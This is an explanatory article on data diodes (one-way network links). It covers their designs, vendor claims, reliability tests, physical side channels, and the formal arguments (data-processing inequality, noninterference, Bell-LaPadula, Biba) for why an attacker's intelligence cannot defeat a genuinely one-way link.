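# Data diodes: does a physically one-way link protect against any attacker, however intelligent?

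## What is a data diode, and what is claimed for it?

A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data pass between two networks in only one direction. The usual design puts a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, with no fibre running back. Armed forces use data diodes to bring outside information into classified networks without letting secrets out. Nuclear power stations use them to send readings out of their control systems without letting commands in.

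Manufacturers and sellers of data diodes argue that no attacker, however clever, can reverse one, because it has no setting to change and no password to guess. Critics mostly accept this but reply that an intruder could still ruin a network even if its diode works perfectly. Harmful data can travel in the direction the link allows, and the computers, settings and people around the link remain ordinary targets.

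How much that matters depends on what the owner wants to protect. Security engineers distinguish three properties. The standard definitions come from the *information security* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): confidentiality means preserving authorised limits on who may see data, integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access. A stolen blueprint is a loss of confidentiality, an improperly altered pump setting is a loss of integrity, and a frozen operator's screen is a loss of availability. A data diode stands between a protected network, whose secrets or correct operation the owner cares about, and a less trusted outside network.

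### Why not a firewall, or no connection at all?

Networks commonly use a firewall to control the traffic between them. It checks each piece of traffic against a list of rules and passes or drops it. An administrator can write rules that allow traffic one way only, but software enforces those rules, and software has flaws. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) points out that an attacker who exploits such a flaw can take over the firewall and rewrite its rules. Story and den Besten are concerned with attacks that use zero-days, flaws for which no fix exists yet, which can succeed even against a fully updated firewall. Zero-days have been scarce and valuable, so attackers have saved them for important targets. Story and den Besten expect this scarcity to protect other targets less, since artificial intelligence is speeding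 up the discovery of new zero-days.

In *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, Stevens (1999) pointed to the number of firewall bugs on a public mailing list and concluded that firewalls would probably never earn a high level of trust. In *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, Scott (2015) notes that a badly configured firewall can also let in unwanted traffic, in some cases all of it, and this takes no skill on the attacker's part.

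An air gap, meaning no network connection at all, creates extra work for people who need to move data. Curt Nilsen, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, described the routine of the 1990s in the patent for his one-way link, *Method for transferring data from an unsecured computer to a secured computer*. Someone had to copy data to a floppy disk, carry it across the room and load it into the secured computer. This was hard to automate and too slow for live data. Each disk also became classified the moment it entered the secured machine, so nobody could use it outside again, and a busy office used up many disks.

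USB sticks have replaced floppies, but Story and den Besten call them insecure as well as cumbersome, since a stick can carry an attack across the air gap. Meanwhile, demand for connection has grown. In *Protecting Networks with Intelligent Diodes*, Dahlstrom and Taylor give the examples of factories that send machine data to cloud services for analysis, and vehicles that report their own wear so that mechanics can replace parts before they fail. An air gap rules out both, but a one-way link lets the data out.

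### Inward and outward links

A one-way link can point either way, and the choice decides what it protects.

An inward link carries data into the protected network. The standard case is a classified military network that needs public or less secret material, such as weather data or news. Nothing goes out through the link, so it protects confidentiality, but it does not keep attacks out. Stevens says that a hostile program or an infected document can arrive through the diode like any other file and, if it runs, destroy data or overload the system, though it cannot send what it finds back through the link. Scott, who calls this arrangement "receive-only", adds that the attacker cannot use the link to scout the network or learn whether the attack worked. That is a real handicap, but it may not matter to an attacker who only wants to cause damage.

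An outward link carries data out of the protected network. A power station can send temperatures and pressures to its owner's business network, while nobody on the business network can send anything to the controllers. This protects integrity and availability. Scott calls this arrangement "transmit-only" and thinks it suits industry better, because a plant operator usually worries more about the process stopping than about someone reading its data. An outward link does not protect secrets, because anything on the protected network can leave through it, whether by accident or because hostile software sent it. Stevens therefore recommended outward links only where both networks held material of the same classification.

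| Link | Permitted direction | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inward link | Outside network to protected network | Confidentiality of the protected network | Integrity and availability: harmful files can enter |
| Outward link | Protected network to outside network | Integrity and availability of the protected network | Confidentiality: secrets can leave |

Even the protection in the third column is limited to one link. Stevens notes that an outward link defends the sending network against attacks from the computers at the far end of that link, but not against attacks through any other connection the network may have. A plant that has a diode on one connection and a forgotten modem on another can still be attacked through the modem.

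### History, users and prices

Scott writes that governments are believed to have been using one-way links by the early 1980s. The idea had appeared in the open literature by 1988, in Cohen's *Designing provably correct information networks with digital diodes*. Australian defence researchers built an optical version and reported on it in 1995. Around the same time, the US Naval Research Laboratory was working on a similar device, the "data pump", which has a large channel into the classified network and a small one back for acknowledging receipt. Stevens describes the data diode as the limiting case of the pump, in which the return channel has zero capacity. His 1999 design used ordinary commercial parts and carried email and files.

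Nilsen received his patent at the end of 1997. He had been working on ways to monitor nuclear material for arms control and wanted to make unclassified readings available to people on both classified and unclassified computers. According to Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure*, the device became fast enough to sell partly because a summer student found the early version too slow and a colleague suggested better network cards. The card supplier put Nilsen in touch with Owl Computing Technologies, which first licensed the technology in 1998 and still sells data diodes under the name Owl Cyber Defense. Vendors have since simplified this history. Mark Toussaint, a product manager at the security company OPSWAT, writes that adversaries first used diodes to share nuclear disarmament data, but Australian work that predates the patent makes this doubtful.

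Most data diodes today are in nuclear power plants and in government systems that handle classified information, according to Story and den Besten. Vendors list many more uses. Toussaint mentions banks sending backups to recovery sites, data centres sending out alarms, and transport operators collecting data from security screening. Such lists include sales the companies hope to make as well as ones they have made. Story and den Besten cite a 2024 industry survey in which data diodes had lower adoption than other security technologies. The survey suggested that the reason was a "reputation for complexity and cost".

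Official interest in data diodes is growing. In January 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued guidance with partner agencies from six other countries, including the FBI and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The guidance, *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, advises operators of computers that run physical processes to make connections outbound-only where they can, and to consider enforcing this with hardware where the threat is high. It also says that an operator who cuts a site off during an attack may be able to leave an outward diode running, and so keep monitoring the plant without giving the attacker a way in.

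Commercial data diodes can sell for more than $100,000, but the essential hardware costs far less. Nilsen estimated under $100 in production quantities. Scott listed two $45 converters, which turn electrical network signals into light, and a $20 cable. Story and den Besten built theirs in 2025 for about $70. Much of the price difference comes from software and support. Ordinary file-transfer programs do not work over a diode because the receiving computer cannot send back a request for missing data. When Story and den Besten sent files with netcat, a simple and widely used network tool, only 93.89% of the transfers succeeded. Better free programs, properly configured, completed every transfer in their tests, but they do not come with the certified equipment or round-the-clock support that some buyers need.

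### Missing hardware and one-way software

The name "data diode" is used for more than one kind of product. NIST's *Data Diode* entry gives "unidirectional gateway" as another name, but its *unidirectional gateway* entry describes a combination of hardware that is physically unable to send anything back and software that copies databases and imitates servers. Here, "data diode" means the one-way device itself, and "unidirectional gateway" means a data diode sold together with the computers and software that pass data through it. Those computers, called proxy hosts, translate normal two-way network traffic into one-way traffic and back again, and attackers can break into them as they can into any other computer. Scott notes that most commercial gateways of his time relied on Linux servers, which become a weakness if nobody keeps them up to date.

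Other products, called "logical" or software-enforced diodes, have working circuits in both directions and rely on a program to block one of them. The German companies genua and Infodas have developed diodes of this type around a microkernel, an operating-system core small enough for experts to examine closely. NCSC mentions a simpler arrangement that combines a protocol that needs no replies with network rules that block return traffic. Either may be good security, but an attacker who gains control of the software that blocks return traffic can make it let that traffic through. Firewalls have the same weakness, with more code to attack. Only a link without return hardware can be called physically enforced, and NCSC notes that this also prevents anyone from switching two-way traffic back on by mistake.

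The device that Dahlstrom and Taylor describe, which Dahlstrom's company sells, is hard to place on either side of this border. Its one-way rule is enforced by a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The circuit board has wiring for both directions, and in the basic design the chip's configuration drops everything that arrives from outside. No ordinary software runs on the chip, so their term "all-hardware" is fair in that sense. But a different configuration of the same chip passes traffic both ways, and some versions accept new circuit blocks through a separate network port. Whoever controls that port may well control the direction of traffic too. A stricter test than whether a device is "hardware" is therefore whether it contains the parts needed for a return signal.

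### The claim in its strongest forms

Nilsen's patent states that his system does not allow the secured computer to send data to the unsecured one "under any circumstances". He told Sandia's newspaper that data will not go in that direction "unless your photodetector turns itself into a light bulb". These are the inventor's claims, and they concern only the direction of data across the link.

Vendors have gone further. Toussaint, in *MetaDefender Diode X™ for High-Security IT Infrastructures*, grants that attackers can trick software and manipulate people, but says "you cannot outsmart physics; its laws are universal". Owl Cyber Defense's *One-Way Data Flow, Secured by Design* says that data diodes "cannot be hacked or used as a threat vector into a network". In a comparison table in its brochure *Fast, hardware-based network security*, the Danish manufacturer Arbit credits its diode with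 100% protection against both data theft and hackers, and gives firewalls and software diodes a "No" for each. Scott, writing for a professional certificate rather than a manufacturer, called data diodes "inherently immune to misconfiguration, backdoors and vulnerabilities" and attributed this to their simplicity.

Descriptions of data diodes mix two claims. The narrow one is that no data can cross the link against the permitted direction. The broad one is that nobody can successfully attack a network behind such a link, which does not follow from the narrow claim. Arbit's table moves from the narrow claim to the broad one. A single diode can stop data theft through the link if it points inward, or stop hackers from entering through the link if it points outward, but it cannot do both. Toussaint's own product comes with software that scans files with more than ten anti-malware engines before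 they cross, which would be unnecessary if one-way links kept out every attack. NCSC, which has no product to sell, writes that "a diode solely ensures data directionality".

The narrow claim is still remarkable because it appears to offer an intelligence-independent guarantee, a security property that holds whatever the attacker knows, computes or invents. Very little in computer security offers this, since attackers can guess passwords and find flaws in firewalls that the programmers missed. Some of the usual arguments for data diodes don't support such a guarantee either. Scott counts it as a strength that hackers have trouble obtaining an industrial gateway to study, and that most attacks assume two-way traffic. He labels both "security through obscurity", and both lose their value as attackers learn more.

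Stevens comes closest to stating the guarantee properly. He writes that when a link carries data only into the protected network, that network's data stays confidential even if malicious software is running on both networks, provided that no fibre leads back and nobody has tampered with the receiving device. An attacker who already controls computers on both sides therefore could not get data out by being better at breaking into computers. Stevens adds that an owner in that position might also be concerned about the system's integrity and availability.

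## What does the optical hardware prevent?

An ordinary fibre connection uses two strands of glass, one for each direction. A transceiver at each end converts between electrical pulses and light. Its transmit port contains a light source, such as a laser or a light-emitting diode (LED), and its receive port contains a light sensor. Each strand runs from one transceiver's transmit port to the other's receive port.

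An engineer can turn a two-strand fiber link into a data diode by leaving out one strand. Stevens calls the missing strand the essential part of the device. The sending computer passes a file to its transceiver as electrical pulses, which the transceiver's light source converts into flashes. The light travels down the remaining strand to the receiving transceiver, where a sensor turns each flash into a small current. The transceiver amplifies that current into pulses that the receiving computer can read. If the receiving computer sends a reply, its transceiver's light source still flashes, but there is no strand to carry the light back.

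A diode made from ordinary transceivers therefore lacks only the return path of a two-way link. The receiving end still has a working light source, and the sending end still has a working sensor.

### Why the sender needs incoming light

Leaving out a strand causes a practical problem because most network equipment will not send unless it also receives. Stevens's sending transceiver needed a carrier signal, a light that shows another transceiver is present. On Ethernet, the standard for most wired networks, two devices exchange signals to agree on a speed before any data moves. Story and den Besten note that this step, called autonegotiation, fails if the sending device gets no light back.

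Stevens solved the problem in 1999 by adding a third transceiver on the sending side, which carried no data and only shone light into the sending transceiver's receive port. He could have modified the sending transceiver instead, but adding a third one was cheaper. Stevens suggested powering the third transceiver from the cable between the sending transceiver and its computer, so it needed no connection to the receiving network.

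Story and den Besten used a splitter, a passive component that divides the light from one fibre between two others. Part of the sender's light goes to the receiver. The rest loops back into the sender's own receive port, where it replaces the light that the other end of a two-way link would send.

Jeffrey Menoher of Owl, the company that licensed Nilsen's patent, criticized such tricks in *All Data Diodes Are Not Equal* (2013), calling them "Ethernet fakeout". He objected that they lose data and that their security depends on how the cables are arranged, which anybody with access can change. Owl's own cards need no such trick because they use a different protocol, which treats the two directions as separate channels and needs no reply. Menoher was selling those cards, and Story and den Besten's results suggest that good software can deal with the lost data. His objection about cables is harder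 to answer, because moving one plug on a home-made diode can restore the return path.

The sender normally waits for a reply as well as for light. Before a computer sends data to an IP address on its local network, it broadcasts a request to find out which device has that address, and no reply can come back over a diode. Story and den Besten had to enter the receiver's details by hand for some programs. Others avoid the lookup by addressing every device on the link at once.

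### Ten thousand transfers per setting

Story and den Besten spent $70 on two TP-Link converters, which join copper network cable to fibre, and one splitter. The receiving converter cannot send anything back because no fibre leads from its transmit port. Story and den Besten attribute this to the electrical tape they put over the port, but the tape is better understood as a precaution against somebody attaching a fibre.

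Story and den Besten then tested how reliably different programs could move data through the device. Each trial sent one gigabit of random data, about 125 megabytes, between two small Linux computers. A checksum, a short value computed from the data, showed whether the received copy matched the original. They ran 10,000 trials for every combination of settings to find the fastest combination that never failed.

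| Program | Setting | Transfers that succeeded | Average time | Size of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | No relevant options | 93.89% | 2.07 s | Not given |
| UDPcast | No error correction, full speed | 78.79% | 1.61 s | 7,709 lines of C |
| UDPcast | 32 repair packets for every 128 data packets, 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s | As above |
| lidi | 2% repair data (the default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s | 3,592 lines of Rust, plus 887,355 in dependencies |
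| lidi | 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s | As above |
| pydiode | Everything sent twice, full speed | 100% | 2.35 s | 1,887 lines of Python |

All of these programs send packets, small blocks of data, without waiting for confirmation. UDPcast and lidi can add repair packets, from which the receiver can reconstruct missing ones. Story and den Besten's own program, pydiode, more crudely repeats each batch. It also sends a checksum at the end, so the receiving program can tell that a transfer has failed. A perfect score over 10,000 trials is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000.

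The fibre caused almost none of the losses. Story and den Besten wrote a minimal test program that recorded which packets went missing. On Linux, 99.99% of the lost packets had reached the receiving computer, but the program there read them too slowly. Packets wait in a buffer, a small area of memory, and the computer discards new arrivals when the buffer is full. In one set of 400,000 trials, 18,484 transfers failed, and the buffer had overflowed in all but eight of those. Only about one packet in 50 million disappeared for some other reason.

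Sending more slowly helped most versions of the test program. But when a single thread both read packets and wrote them out, 99.61% of transfers succeeded at full speed and only 32.62% at 500 megabits per second. Giving the writing to a separate thread worked much better. Adjusting the software also helped in Australian tests from 1998 that Stevens cites. With larger buffers and a higher priority for the receiving program, data crossed a diode without loss at 98% of the capacity of a 10-megabit link.

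Stevens's own software numbered each file so that a program on the receiving side could detect gaps and list the missing files. In his scheme, a person passes this list back to the sender. Stevens warned against returning it electronically because even a list of missing files could serve as a covert channel, a way of sending information through something not meant to carry it.

A larger program is harder to check for flaws, which matters most on the receiving side, where the code has to handle whatever an attacker sends. The fastest reliable program, lidi, has a modest core but relies on almost 890,000 lines of third-party code. An organisation that chose a diode for its simplicity would save three quarters of a second per gigabit by using lidi instead of pydiode, but it would need several hundred times as much code.

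Story and den Besten measured reliability and did not try to send anything backwards through the diode. An ordinary two-way Ethernet cable also ran directly between their two test computers so that one could control the other, and each computer had a two-way link to the campus network. These connections were sensible in a laboratory, and the researchers checked the converters' activity lights to make sure that the test data went through the diode. But the diode would not protect anyone who copied the whole setup, because data could travel back over the Ethernet cable.

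On Mac minis, pydiode completed every transfer that they counted, but the computers themselves sometimes crashed, which no diode can prevent. When they tried to reproduce the fault by sending data continuously, the computers crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours.

### Stevens's two conditions

Stevens's guarantee depends on no fibre running back to the sender and nobody tampering with the receiving transceiver. He was concerned that someone might replace the sensor with a part that can both receive and transmit. He argued that if both conditions hold, nobody has to trust anything else in the system.

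He also warned about transceivers that use a single fibre for both directions. In these, light enters and leaves through the same optical component, so the strand that carries the permitted data is also a return path. An engineer who bought this type by mistake could run one strand between two boxes and create a normal two-way link that looks like a diode from the outside.

Stevens thought that both conditions were easy to check. He was surely right about the first, at least in a tidy room, since a person can trace a cable by hand. The second is harder to check because a light sensor sits inside a sealed transceiver, and few owners would know what to look for if they opened it.

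### A diode in a mint tin

Jones and Bowersox, two computer scientists at the University of Iowa, gave up fibre altogether because of this problem. Their 2006 paper, *Secure Data Export and Auditing using Data Diodes*, describes an outward link for publishing election results online without exposing the computer that counts the votes. They also required that an election observer with very little technical knowledge be able to see for themselves that data could only leave.

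That requirement ruled out USB and Ethernet, which both need signals in two directions at a low level, even when the user only wants to send. Jones and Bowersox also rejected fibre equipment, because an observer would probably have to take it apart to see which way the data travels. They chose the RS-232 serial port, an old and slow type of connection that can send without any reply.

Their device has fewer than 20 components and no microchips. Two red LEDs shine on light sensors, and it all fits in a mint tin. An observer can open the tin, take out the circuit board and inspect it from every side. All the copper tracks are on the same side as the components, which makes the board easy to compare with its diagram. The instructions also explain how the circuit works. The design can be split in two, with one half on each side of a window, such as the one that often separates the counting room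 from the observers.

The drawback is low speed. The prototype worked reliably at 9,600 bits per second, roughly 100,000 times slower than Story and den Besten's converters. It would need more than a day to move the gigabit that they sent in a couple of seconds. This hardly matters for an election, because vote totals are short lines of text, but it would rule the design out for video or backups.

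Jones and Bowersox also considered the data pump, the US Navy design with a narrow return channel for acknowledgements. They rejected it partly because it was too complicated for an observer to judge, and partly because they would not accept even one bit in the wrong direction. Their example of a dangerous one-bit message was "nobody is watching so it is safe to cheat now". A single bit is enough if the attacker has already planted a program that can interpret it. Allowing nothing back is a much stricter standard than allowing very little, and it is the right one for a device that is supposed to provide a guarantee.

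Even in this design, observers can trace the circuit but cannot tell by eye which part emits light and which detects it. Jones and Bowersox first planned to use cadmium-sulphide photocells as sensors, because these look nothing like a light source. The photocells were far too slow, so they switched to phototransistors, which come in the same plastic packages as LEDs. If the emitter and detector are hard to tell apart in an open tin with fewer than 20 parts, Stevens's second condition is harder to verify in a sealed fibre transceiver than he suggested.

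Manufacturers can make the condition easier to meet by removing the spare half of each transceiver. According to the document that its manufacturer submitted for security certification, the STEng data diode's sending module contains only an optical transmitter. OPSWAT's certification document describes transceivers that the company has modified so that one side can only transmit and the other can only receive. Both documents are in the sec-certs database. Owl sells a send-only card and a receive-only card, connected by a single fibre.

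This is an improvement on tape and a missing cable. A return signal needs a light source at the receiving end, a sensor at the sending end and a path between them. A home-made diode lacks only the path. If somebody swapped Owl's receiving card for a two-way one, the sending card would still have no sensor. Menoher concludes that the link stays one-way even if one side fails completely. He also points out that each network's owner can look after the card on their own side, which is useful when the two owners do not trust each other. These are a vendor's arguments, but they follow from the layout if the cards contain what Owl says they do.

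### Can the parts run backwards?

No law of nature keeps data from going the wrong way through these parts, although Toussaint's line about physics and Nilsen's joke about a photodetector turning into a light bulb both suggest that one does. Glass fibre carries light equally well in either direction, and so does a splitter. The light source and the sensor are also more alike than their names suggest.

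*Very Low-Cost Sensing and Communication Using Bidirectional LEDs* (Dietz, Yerazunis and Leigh, 2003) points out that LEDs are also photodiodes, so they can detect light as well as emit it. In the paper's design, both legs of an LED are connected to pins on a small processor. The LED lights up when current flows forwards. To sense light, the processor briefly applies a reverse voltage, which charges the LED, then disconnects one pin and times how long the charge takes to drain. Light falling on the LED drains it faster, so a short time means that light is present.

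Dietz and colleagues pointed two of these LEDs at each other and had them take turns flashing and sensing, with a long flash for a one and a short flash for a zero. They got about 250 bits per second in each direction at up to three centimetres. Compared with a normal LED circuit, this needed one more processor pin and one more copper track, which they describe as essentially free. Such a small change would be easy for the owner of a data diode to overlook.

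Some circuits already allow this, presumably without their designers having intended it. In *LaserShark*, Kühnapfel, Schneider and colleagues (2021) aimed a laser at the indicator lights of ordinary office equipment that was already running the researchers' software. They sent in data at up to 18,200 bits per second, without errors, over distances of up to 30 metres indoors. This works only if the LED connects directly to a processor pin that software can read as well as write. They checked the specifications of 1,394 circuit boards and found LEDs on pins of this general type in 679 of them.

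Sensors can also emit light. The best evidence comes from avalanche photodiodes, sensors in which a single particle of light can set off a cascade of electrical charge. In *The breakdown flash of Silicon Avalance Photodiodes* (2001), Kurtsiefer, Zarda and colleagues studied the faint flash that silicon avalanche photodiodes give off during the cascade. They worried that an eavesdropper on quantum cryptography equipment could detect it.

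*Breakdown flash at telecom wavelengths in InGaAs avalanche photodiodes* (Shi, Lim and colleagues, 2017) reports the same effect in sensors for the light used in telephone and internet fibres. The researchers connected two commercial photon counters to each other and kept everything dark. Heat alone set off one counter about 10,000 times a second and the other about 5,000 times. After roughly 0.4% of these events, the counter at the other end registered a flash. Since the counters detect only about a tenth of the photons that reach them, the researchers estimated that, on average, at least one photon came out of the fibre connector for every 25 events. An optical filter cut detected flashes by a factor of about 100.

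A photodetector can emit a faint flash of light, but this does not give an attacker a way through a normal data diode. The photon counters that flash run at a voltage so high that one photon triggers a cascade, while ordinary network receivers run at lower voltages. An attacker would also need to control when the flash happened and have something close to a photon counter at the other end. The accurate claim is therefore that a particular sensor in a particular circuit emits too little light for the equipment at the other end to detect, rather than that a sensor cannot emit light.

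### An attacker with software at both ends

Stevens says that confidentiality survives when an attacker controls every program on both computers but cannot touch the equipment.

An attacker at the receiving end needs to get light into the fibre. They can command the network card to flash its transmit port, but no fibre is connected to that port. The sensor is connected to the fibre, and its material may well be able to glow if enough current flows through it in the right direction. In an ordinary receiver, however, the circuit behind the sensor is an amplifier for tiny incoming currents, and no instruction the computer runs can push a current through that amplifier and out through the sensor.

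At the sending end, the attacker needs to detect light coming out of the fibre. The light source might respond to it a little, as an LED does, but the circuit that drives the source does not normally report the source's voltage to the computer. To copy what Dietz and colleagues did, the attacker would need the extra pin they used, which software cannot add.

The splitter design deserves slightly more suspicion here than Stevens's. Story and den Besten's sender has a working sensor in its receive port, and the splitter connects that sensor to the fibre that leads to the receiver. If light entered that fibre at the receiving end, most of it would go to the sender's light source, but a little might reflect off a joint and reach the sensor. Shi and colleagues saw what were probably reflections of this kind in their own fibres. The design therefore depends almost entirely on the receiving end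 being unable to emit light into that fibre. In Stevens's design, a separate fibre connects the sender's sensor to the third transceiver and goes nowhere near the receiving network. Story and den Besten did not test whether this difference matters in practice, and with ordinary converters it probably does not.

An attacker who can only run software cannot lay a fibre or rewire an amplifier, however skilled they are at programming, so the guarantee is not weak just because it rests on circuits rather than on a law of physics. But the guarantee depends on what is inside the box. Menoher's statement that "the only attack is physical substitution" is about right for fixed circuits of the kind he describes, though not for a transceiver whose internal program could change how its parts are connected, or for one manufactured with an extra pin.

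### Shared power and control wires

The two halves of a diode can also affect each other electrically. If they share a power supply, one half can lower the voltage slightly by drawing more current, and the other half may be able to detect the drop.

*C3APSULe* (Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer, 2020) showed that this works between separate, unmodified circuit boards. Each board carried a field-programmable gate array, the type of reconfigurable chip that Dahlstrom and Taylor use in their diode. The boards needed no data connection, only a shared power supply of the kind found in a desktop computer. On the transmitting board, many small circuits switched on and off together to vary the load on the supply. On the receiving board, similar circuits ran slightly faster or slower as the voltage changed, and counting their cycles revealed the signal.

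The disturbance was too faint for simple counting. Giechaskiel and colleagues had to load the receiving board's voltage regulator with extra circuits, which made it worse at smoothing out changes from outside. They sent each bit as a pair of periods, busy then idle for a one and idle then busy for a zero, so that slow drifts in voltage would not matter. Some configurations reached 100% accuracy. An ordinary processor or graphics card could also act as the transmitter by alternating between heavy and light work.

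The survey *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) gives this channel's speed as 6.1 bits per second, with more than 90% accuracy. That is far slower than a gigabit link, but fast enough to leak an encryption key. A typical 256-bit key would take about 42 seconds to send once, and perhaps a few minutes with enough repetition to correct the errors. For an inward link that protects secrets, losing a key could be as bad as losing the documents.

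Receiving the signal is the difficult part. Giechaskiel and colleagues note that ordinary processors cannot detect such small voltage changes, while a reconfigurable chip gives its user sufficiently low-level access to build a detector. In a diode, software at the receiving end could easily vary the load, but the sending end would need a reconfigurable chip to detect the changes, and the attacker would need permission to reprogram it. A diode made from fixed parts is therefore less exposed than one with a reconfigurable chip on a shared supply. *Information Leakage through Physical Layer Supply Voltage Coupling Vulnerability* (2024) describes a related attack that takes confidential information from off-the-shelf devices on a shared supply, also without changing their hardware.

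Giving each side its own power supply is a simple and fairly cheap remedy. The document for the STEng diode specifies two physically separate circuit boards with independent power supplies. Stevens's layout, with a workstation on each side, suits the same separation. Somebody who builds a diode from two converters and plugs both into the same power adapter has created a small connection between the two sides that no network diagram shows. It is doubtful that software could use this connection with converters that simple, but a second adapter costs less than testing whether it could.

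Control wires need the same scrutiny. A designer who puts both halves of the diode in one box may want a shared reset button, a common management chip or a wire that signals when the receiver is ready for more data. The ready signal would make the software far more reliable, since most of the losses that Story and den Besten recorded came from a receiver that could not keep up. But it would also send a bit from the receiver back to the sender, which Jones and Bowersox refused to allow.

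Computers also leak information through radio waves, sound, heat and magnetic fields. Kühnapfel and colleagues list published attacks that use each of these to get data out of machines with no network connection.

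## Why would an attacker's intelligence make no difference?

Suppose a data diode works exactly as intended and nothing else connects the two networks. An attacker on the outside network might have more computing power than anyone has today and know every detail of the equipment. The argument that neither advantage would help them has two versions, one about secrets and one about correct operation.

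### Secrets

Let S be the secret, such as an encryption key or a report stored on a classified network behind an inward link. Let Y be every signal that reaches the outside network during the attack, plus anything else the outsider can see, hear or measure in that time.

The mutual information of S and Y, written I(S; Y), measures how much Y reveals about S. It is the average number of bits of uncertainty about S that someone loses by learning Y. If S is the result of a fair coin toss and Y is an accurate report of it, I(S; Y) is 1 bit. If the report is wrong at random 11% of the time, I(S; Y) is about half a bit. If the report is about some other coin, I(S; Y) is zero.

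An attacker will analyse Y somehow. Write f for the method and f(Y) for whatever it produces. The data-processing inequality is then:

I(S; f(Y)) ≤ I(S; Y)

Analysing an observation Y cannot increase the information it holds about the secret S. The method f can be a computer program, a thousand codebreakers or a machine more intelligent than any person, and it can include random guesses. The one condition, according to lecture notes from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, is that whoever produces f(Y) has to work from Y, with no separate access to S.

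The proof calculates in two ways how much Y and f(Y) together reveal about S. The total equals what Y reveals plus whatever f(Y) adds for somebody who already knows Y, which is zero because f(Y) came from Y. The total also equals what f(Y) reveals plus whatever Y adds for somebody who knows only f(Y), which cannot be negative. So f(Y) alone reveals at most as much about S as Y alone.

Mutual information is never negative, and notes on MIT OpenCourseWare show that I(S; Y) is zero exactly when S and Y are independent. If I(S; Y) = 0, then I(S; f(Y)) = 0 for every function f. Yao Xie sums up the theorem in lecture slides for a Duke University course as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

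Attackers also choose what to send into the protected network, and a clever one will choose each message based on earlier results. This gains them nothing if there is no return path, because those results do not depend on the secret, whatever they sent.

The diode can guarantee only that the link adds nothing to what an attacker can learn about the secret. Even with a diode, somebody who has observed nothing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit code. Attackers can also work out some secrets from public facts. A randomly chosen key has no connection with anything else in the world, but the design of a weapon depends on physics that outsiders can study. For a secret of that sort, I(S; Y) is above zero before anyone installs a network, and a more intelligent attacker may well deduce more of it.

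Mutual information is also symmetric, meaning I(S; Y) always equals I(Y; S), so it cannot show which way information travelled. When a weather forecast enters a classified network through an inward link, both networks hold the same forecast, and the mutual information between them is large even though nothing has leaked. The argument therefore works only if S originated inside. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean makes a related criticism of an earlier theory of computer security, which he thinks describes the sharing of information rather than its flow. He adds that handling cause and effect properly in such theories is "very tricky".

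### Correct operation

An owner who installs an outward link mainly wants the plant to behave the same way whatever anyone on the outside network does. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined this idea precisely in *Security Policies and Security Models* and called it noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

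Their definition treats the system as a machine with a set of possible states. Users give commands, and a fixed rule determines how each command changes the state. Another rule determines what each user sees in each state. A "user" can be a person or a program, so a pump controller counts as one, and it "sees" the readings and settings it receives.

Let w be any sequence of commands from any of the users. Let G be the group of outsiders, and let P(w) be the same sequence after deleting every command that came from G. Write out(w, u) for what user u sees after the sequence w. The outsiders do not interfere with the insiders if:

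out(w, u) = out(P(w), u), for every sequence w and every insider u

Suppose an outsider sends a file, an operator opens a valve, the outsider sends 10,000 packets, and the operator reads a pressure gauge. Deleting the outsider's actions leaves a sequence in which the operator opens the valve and reads the gauge. If the equation holds, the gauge shows the same pressure in both cases.

The attacker's intelligence affects the choice of w. An expert might invent a sequence that nobody has seen before, but the equation has to hold for every possible sequence, so whichever one outsiders choose has no effect on the insiders. This covers availability as well as integrity, since a frozen screen would change what the operator sees.

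The same requirement protects secrets if the two groups are swapped. Behind a link that only carries data inward, the insiders should not interfere with the outsiders, which means that nothing done on the classified network changes what anyone outside can see. Goguen and Meseguer call such insiders "invisible". SRI, the institute where they worked, says noninterference has since served as a formal foundation for military rules on classified information.

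The equation compares two histories that start from the same state, so it doesn't cover anything already wrong with that state. If the controllers already contain a hostile program with a timer when the diode is installed, the program can wreck the plant while the outsiders do nothing, and the equation still holds. McLean argues that models of this type need to treat programs as explicit inputs, which would at least make somebody ask where each program came from. Goguen and Meseguer also leave out equipment faults, which can occur without an attacker.

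### Bell-LaPadula and Biba

Military computing already had rules about which way information could flow. In the early 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, devised one to protect secrecy. A person or program may read material only at or below their own classification level, and may write only at or above it. Information can therefore move up to more secret levels but never down. A few years later, Kenneth Biba reversed the directions to protect integrity. Under his rule, a program may not read from sources less trusted than itself or write to places more trusted than itself.

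Story and den Besten base the case for data diodes on two rules. Under Bell-LaPadula, if nothing can leave a system that holds secrets, the secrets stay confidential even after an attacker has compromised the system. Under Biba, if a trusted system cannot receive anything from less trusted ones, those systems cannot compromise it.

When users at different security levels share one computer, software has to enforce the rules by checking every read and write. Designers in 1982 commonly exempted certain "trusted processes" from these checks, which Goguen and Meseguer thought unnecessarily dangerous. An owner who gives each level its own computers and connects the levels only by diodes doesn't need the checks. Even a program with permission to send data backwards through a diode would have no means of doing it.

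The two rules also explain why one diode cannot protect everything. The outside network is usually both less secret and less trustworthy than the protected one. Bell-LaPadula then allows only an inward link and Biba only an outward one, so an owner who insists on both rules cannot have any link.

### Security that rests on hard problems

Most computer security offers a weaker guarantee than a data diode does. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, the paper that introduced public-key encryption, Diffie and Hellman (1976) call a system unconditionally secure if it resists every attack, however much computation the attacker can do, and computationally secure if unlimited computation would break it but the attack takes too much computation to be practical.

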